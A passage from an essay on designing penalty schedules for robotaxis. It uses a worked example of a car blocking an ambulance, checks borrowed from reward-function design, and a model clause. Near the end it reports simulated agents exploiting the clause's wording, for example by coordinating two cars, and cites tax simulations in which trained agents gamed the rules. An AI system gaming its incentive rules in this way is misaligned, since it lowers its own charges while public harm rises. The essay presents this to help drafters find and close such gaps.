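For a blocked street, *x* is the number of minutes it stays blocked and *G* is what the company saves by not sending somebody sooner. Each extra minute must therefore cost the company at least as much as it saves by waiting. This condition only keeps long obstructions from being profitable. To rank an obstruction correctly against other harms, the charge must also be proportional to the harm.

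Stigler warned that doubling or halving every charge in a well-made schedule distorts it. In the earlier pedestrian example, doubling every charge left the ranking of the two manoeuvres unchanged because the charges were the developer's only cost. When one option also saves time or money, doubling the charges can change the choice.

Marginal deterrence requires an authority to keep penalties for lesser wrongs moderate so that it can penalize worse ones more heavily. Some people will then commit lesser wrongs that a heavier penalty would have deterred. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models people who choose how harmful an activity to engage in while an authority monitors every level at the same rate. It concludes that for the less harmful acts, expected penalties should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. Such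 an exemption is riskier when applied to a fleet than to individual people, because software can use it on every trip.

### The car in front of the ambulance

A robotaxi has stalled in a narrow street because its software has low confidence in any route past some roadworks, and an ambulance comes up behind it. The numbers in this example are invented. The car should move, because waiting for help would block the ambulance for five minutes and do $8,000 of harm, while moving off by itself has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 million injury, an expected harm of $5,000.

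The table assumes that the developer pays in full for any injury. It also includes a harder case, in which moving has a 0.9% chance of causing the same injury. The expected harm of moving is then $45,000, so the car should stay.

| Charge per minute of blocking | Cost of blocking for five minutes | Choice when moving costs $5,000 | Choice when moving costs $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Stays (wrong) | Stays (right) |
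| $1,600 | $8,000 | Moves (right) | Stays (right) |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | Moves (right) | **Moves (wrong)** |

A city council angry about blocked ambulances might well choose $10,000. The car would then clear the street in the harder case too, causing $37,000 more expected harm than waiting would.

With a charge of *r* dollars a minute, the car moves whenever its chance *p* of causing the injury satisfies

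$$5{,}000{,}000\,p<5r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{r}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

At $1,600 a minute, the limit is 0.16%, which is also the risk at which moving and staying do equal harm. At $10,000 a minute, the limit rises to 1%.

The right charge for blocking depends on the other entries in the schedule. If a cap on damages meant that the developer paid for only half the injury, a charge of $1,600 a minute would make the car accept a risk of up to 0.32%. The drafter would have to remove the cap or lower the charge to $800 a minute.

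The harm from a minute of delay varies. French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, cite research in which a ten-minute cut in emergency response time lowered the chance of death by as much as a third, but a patient with a sprained ankle loses little by waiting. The car has no information about who is in the ambulance, so a charge per minute can at best reflect the average harm.

The charge would probably do more good by leading the developer to hire more remote staff than by changing the car's choice. If a fleet blocks ambulances 100 times a year and extra staff would cut each delay from five minutes to two, hiring them would save the developer $480,000 a year in charges without raising anyone's risk of injury.

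### Does the charge rise with the harm?

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for reward functions, each with a way to fix functions that fail it. A similar list of six questions works for penalty schedules.

To test a penalty schedule, a drafter lists the outcomes from least to most harmful and writes the expected charge beside each, allowing for the chance that nobody proves the case. The expected charge divided by the harm should be about the same in every row. If one row differs from the rest, the drafter changes its charge.

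One of the checks for reward functions is whether two terms measure the same outcome. The same problem arises in law when a city's fine, a fire department's bill and a court's damages all cover the same delay, so the developer pays for it three times. The drafter therefore has to add up everything the developer pays for an outcome.

Penalizing innocent conduct also weakens deterrence. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference between the consequences of offending and of obeying the law. If officers reported every robotaxi near a fire, whether or not it was in the way, a developer would gain less by keeping its cars clear.

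### Does behaviour change at a threshold for no good reason?

A drafter can plot the penalty against whatever the rule measures and look for sudden jumps. California's fine for blocking first responders begins at 30 minutes, so it gives a developer a reason to cut a delay from 31 minutes to 29 but none to cut it from 29 to 5.

Drivers do respond to steps in a penalty schedule. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, the working-paper version of the German speeding study, also examined a 2009 reform that raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit. The share of vehicles going that fast fell by 25%. Hansen (2014), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, found that American drivers whose blood alcohol was just over the legal limit were up to 17% less likely to reoffend than those just under it. Exceeding a higher threshold, where penalties are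 heavier, reduced reoffending by a further 9%. But Hansen recommends penalties that rise steadily with blood alcohol, which he expects to better deter the drivers most likely to kill someone.

The best argument for steps is that people can remember them. In a survey, Traxler and colleagues asked about 1,000 Germans where each step lay, and the most common answer for each was correct. They calculated that a smooth schedule would improve on a stepped one only if at most 12% of drivers stopped paying attention to it. Software does not have these limits of memory and attention, so a schedule for automated vehicles can be smooth even if one for human drivers should have steps.

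The repair is to charge by the unit. The Netherlands already does this for human drivers, who pay more for each extra km/h.

### Does doing nothing have a cost?

Penalty schedules usually list actions, such as speeding or running a light, and may omit the harm of standing still. Charging for delay fixes this, but the ambulance example shows that the charge can be too high. The drafter should therefore calculate the injury risk at which moving and staying cost the same, as a designer would for a reward function. At $1,600 a minute, this risk was 0.16%. At $10,000 it would be 1%, so a council should charge that much only if it would defend that risk in public.

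### Does hiding an event pay?

Some American hit-and-run laws once gave drunk drivers a reason to flee. Until 2013, a driver in Texas who fled a fatal crash faced at most 10 years in prison, while one who stayed and was found to be drunk faced up to 20. French and Gumus describe similar gaps in Florida and Pennsylvania. Texas has since made the maximum sentences equal, and Pennsylvania has done the same with its minimums.

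The sentence for fleeing a crash has to be longer than the sentence for staying, because drivers who flee may never be convicted. If half of them are not, a 20-year sentence for fleeing is an expected sentence of 10 years. Fleeing can also destroy evidence. The driver who killed the Miami cyclist Aaron Cohen in 2012 turned himself in 17 hours later, too late for a reliable alcohol test.

French and Gumus used data from all 50 states for 1982 to 2008, when most states lowered the legal limit for blood alcohol from 0.10 to 0.08. Hit-and-run deaths rose by 8.3% with the lower limit, while other road deaths showed no similar rise. The average state had about 32 hit-and-run deaths a year, so the increase was between two and three deaths per state each year. Time reported a similar pattern in Ohio in the early 1980s, where alcohol-related accidents fell by 20% after a tougher law but hit-and-runs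 by drunk drivers rose by 8%. The tougher law may still have been worthwhile, since the 20% fall applies to a much larger group of accidents.

Raising the penalty for fleeing may not help much. *Stay or Flee?* examines two reforms that raised it, in 2003 and 2016, and argues that harsher penalties do not work as intended. A company with lawyers and several days to decide probably responds more to penalties than a frightened driver does, but raising the chance of discovery works more reliably for both. The fix is to collect evidence that the developer does not control, and then set the charge for an unreported event above the ordinary charge divided by the chance of discovery.

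### Does the charge depend on who the victim is?

The drafter can change the victim's age, income, address or degree of fault in a case while keeping the injury the same. If the charge changes, the developer has a reason to protect some people less. China's old compensation rules failed this test because they set lower compensation for rural victims.

The developer's charge should rise with the severity of the injury. If a motorcyclist without a helmet is hurt more badly, the developer should pay more, even if the motorcyclist broke the law. The schedule should therefore set what the developer pays separately from what the victim receives.

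### Can the duty pass to someone else at the last moment?

A robotaxi has no driver to blame after a late handover, but its developer may use a contractor's remote workers or a towing firm. If the contract also shifts liability to a contractor with few assets, most of the charge may go unpaid.

The solution is to determine responsibility as of the moment the trouble began, and to keep the developer liable to the public whatever its contracts say. The developer can still recover the money from a contractor that was at fault.

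### A model clause

Here is an invented first draft of a rule on blocked ambulances, using the charge that worked in the example:

> A developer whose automated vehicle obstructs an emergency vehicle for more than two minutes shall pay $1,600 for each further minute, unless a human has taken control of the vehicle.

It reads sensibly. The two minutes excuse brief stops, and the exception seems fair to a company whose staff are already dealing with the problem. The six questions give these results:

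| Question | First draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with harm? | Counts only the time the car is in the way, so an ambulance that turns round after one minute and loses six on a detour costs nothing | Count the ambulance's whole delay |
| Threshold? | Five minutes cost $4,800, less than the $5,000 risk of moving, so the car stays | Count from the first second |
| Cost of doing nothing? | Yes, but only after two minutes | The same |
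| Does hiding pay? | Yes, because the developer has no duty to report | Require a report and charge more for silence |
| Depends on the victim? | No | None needed |
| Can the duty pass to someone else? | Yes, if a remote worker takes control just before two minutes are up | Ignore later changes of control |

A revised version might read:

> When an automated vehicle delays an emergency vehicle, its developer shall pay $1,600 for each minute of delay, counted from the first second. The developer shall report the delay within 24 hours and shall pay ten times the charge if it does not. A later change of control does not affect these duties.

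The five-minute delay now costs $8,000, so the car moves. Hiding the delay saves money only if the chance of discovery is below 10%, which is unlikely where the ambulance service keeps its own record of each journey.

The revision creates new difficulties. A delay is harder to measure than an obstruction, because someone has to estimate when the ambulance would otherwise have arrived. The developer may also not know that an ambulance turned off two streets back. To avoid the tenfold charge for not reporting, it might report every siren its cars detect. That charge should therefore apply only when the car recorded the delay or somebody told the developer about it.

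### Testing the clause on simulated agents

Reading a schedule is best for finding gaps that the reader already suspects. To find others, the drafter can write the schedule as computer code and add it to a traffic simulator. A software agent then searches for the behaviour that minimises the developer's combined time, spending and charges. A separate program adds up the harm, which is not included in the agent's score. The analyst looks for runs in which the charges fell while the harm rose.

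Suppose the agents control two cars from rival companies, one behind the other in the narrow street, and the ambulance can pass only if both move. Moving both cars does $10,000 of expected harm and leaving them does $8,000, so they should stay. But under the revised clause, each developer pays $8,000 for the same delay. Each developer saves $3,000 if both cars move, so the agents move them.

Dividing one $8,000 charge between the cars helps because each pays $4,000 for staying. But if one car moves anyway, the other must pay the full $8,000 to stay, so moving becomes the cheaper option for it too. A drafter who considers only one car would miss these effects.

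Researchers have tested other rules in similar ways. Di and colleagues, whose simulated drivers could become less careful as the road grew safer, also found a flaw in an earlier formula for dividing the loss from a crash, and replaced it. The earlier formula split the loss in proportion to each driver's distance from the required level of care, whether above or below it. Suppose the required level is 10. If drivers A and B have care levels of 8 and 9, A fell short by twice as much and bears two thirds of the loss. If their levels are 12 and 11 and they still crash, A is again twice as far from 10 and again bears two thirds, although she was the more careful driver.

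Researchers have studied tax law more closely. In *Detecting Tax Evasion* (2016), Erik Hemberg and colleagues at MIT and the research organisation MITRE turned parts of American partnership tax law into code. Simulated taxpayers evolved chains of transactions that reduced their tax, while simulated auditors evolved ways of detecting them. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained simulated workers under different income taxes. Some workers learned to lower their average tax by alternating between high and low earnings.

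These studies show that agents can find gaps in a written rule, but companies might not use the same gaps. A simulator also cannot reveal a harm that its programmers left out.

### Review before adoption and revision after it

An adversarial review can find some of what a simulator omits. The authority gives the draft to a team and asks for the cheapest way to obey its wording while doing harm. The team should include ambulance crews and insurers as well as engineers. Developers' engineers would be the best reviewers, but their employers may profit from keeping quiet about a gap in the draft, so the authority might pay a reward for each gap reported.

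Ordinary legislative review already does a little of this. In July 2026, the California Assembly's Committee on Communications and Conveyance examined a draft of SB 1246 under which contractors could supply technicians only if they employed at least 50. Its analysis noted that a small towing firm nearby might clear a car sooner, and warned that the draft's definition of a fleetwide emergency could cover a fault in a few cars and overload emergency officials with notifications. As enacted, SB 1246 requires notice of a failure only if the failure may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response.

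Some gaps will survive any review, and lawmakers often close them only after a death. Florida's law on drunk drivers who flee is named after Aaron Cohen and took effect in 2014, two years after he was killed. A scheduled revision can close gaps without waiting for a death. After a year, the authority could check whether delays cluster just below any threshold, and compare developers' reports with ambulance records to estimate how many delays went unreported. Some of the data will come from SB 1246, which requires companies to send the DMV quarterly figures on obstructions and response times from July 2028.

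Frequent changes to the penalty schedule make costs harder to predict and give companies more chances to lobby. A legislature could limit both problems by writing the schedule's structure into the statute and letting the regulator adjust the amounts once a year within set bounds.

### What the four views would accept

Supporters of all four views could accept most of this process, though they would disagree about the clause itself. None of them wants a schedule that rewards hiding or lets a duty end at the last second, and all would benefit from learning about a gap early.

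Suppose the car waits because moving would carry a 0.9% chance of injury. Waiting is the right choice, but the developer still pays $8,000 under the clause. Supporters of full-cost liability would approve, because the ambulance was late and the company could have hired more remote staff. Supporters of the careful-driver standard would object that a driver who rightly waits is not at fault, and would add a defence for such cases. The defence would not change the car's choice, but it would give the developer less reason to improve its staffing, unless courts also judge how carefully the developer planned.

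Those who prefer permits would question whether a company should be allowed to delay ambulances as long as it pays. They could accept the charge and the reports as a record of conduct, but would want a fleet with repeated delays to lose access to some streets or hours of operation. Such a restriction would take effect at a threshold, so the drafter would have to check that a developer doesn't become less careful when its count of delays is well below that threshold. Several small restrictions would have less of this effect than one large one.

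Supporters of changing the machine's objective would want developers to train cars on the best available estimate of harm and keep the clause out of the training score. If every charge matched the harm, training on the charges would produce the same driving. If the clause mistakenly set the charge at $10,000 a minute, a car trained on the charges would take the 0.9% risk, while a car trained on harm would wait and its developer would pay $50,000. Full-cost supporters would reply that few developers will choose the more expensive car, so the authority has to correct the charge in any case.
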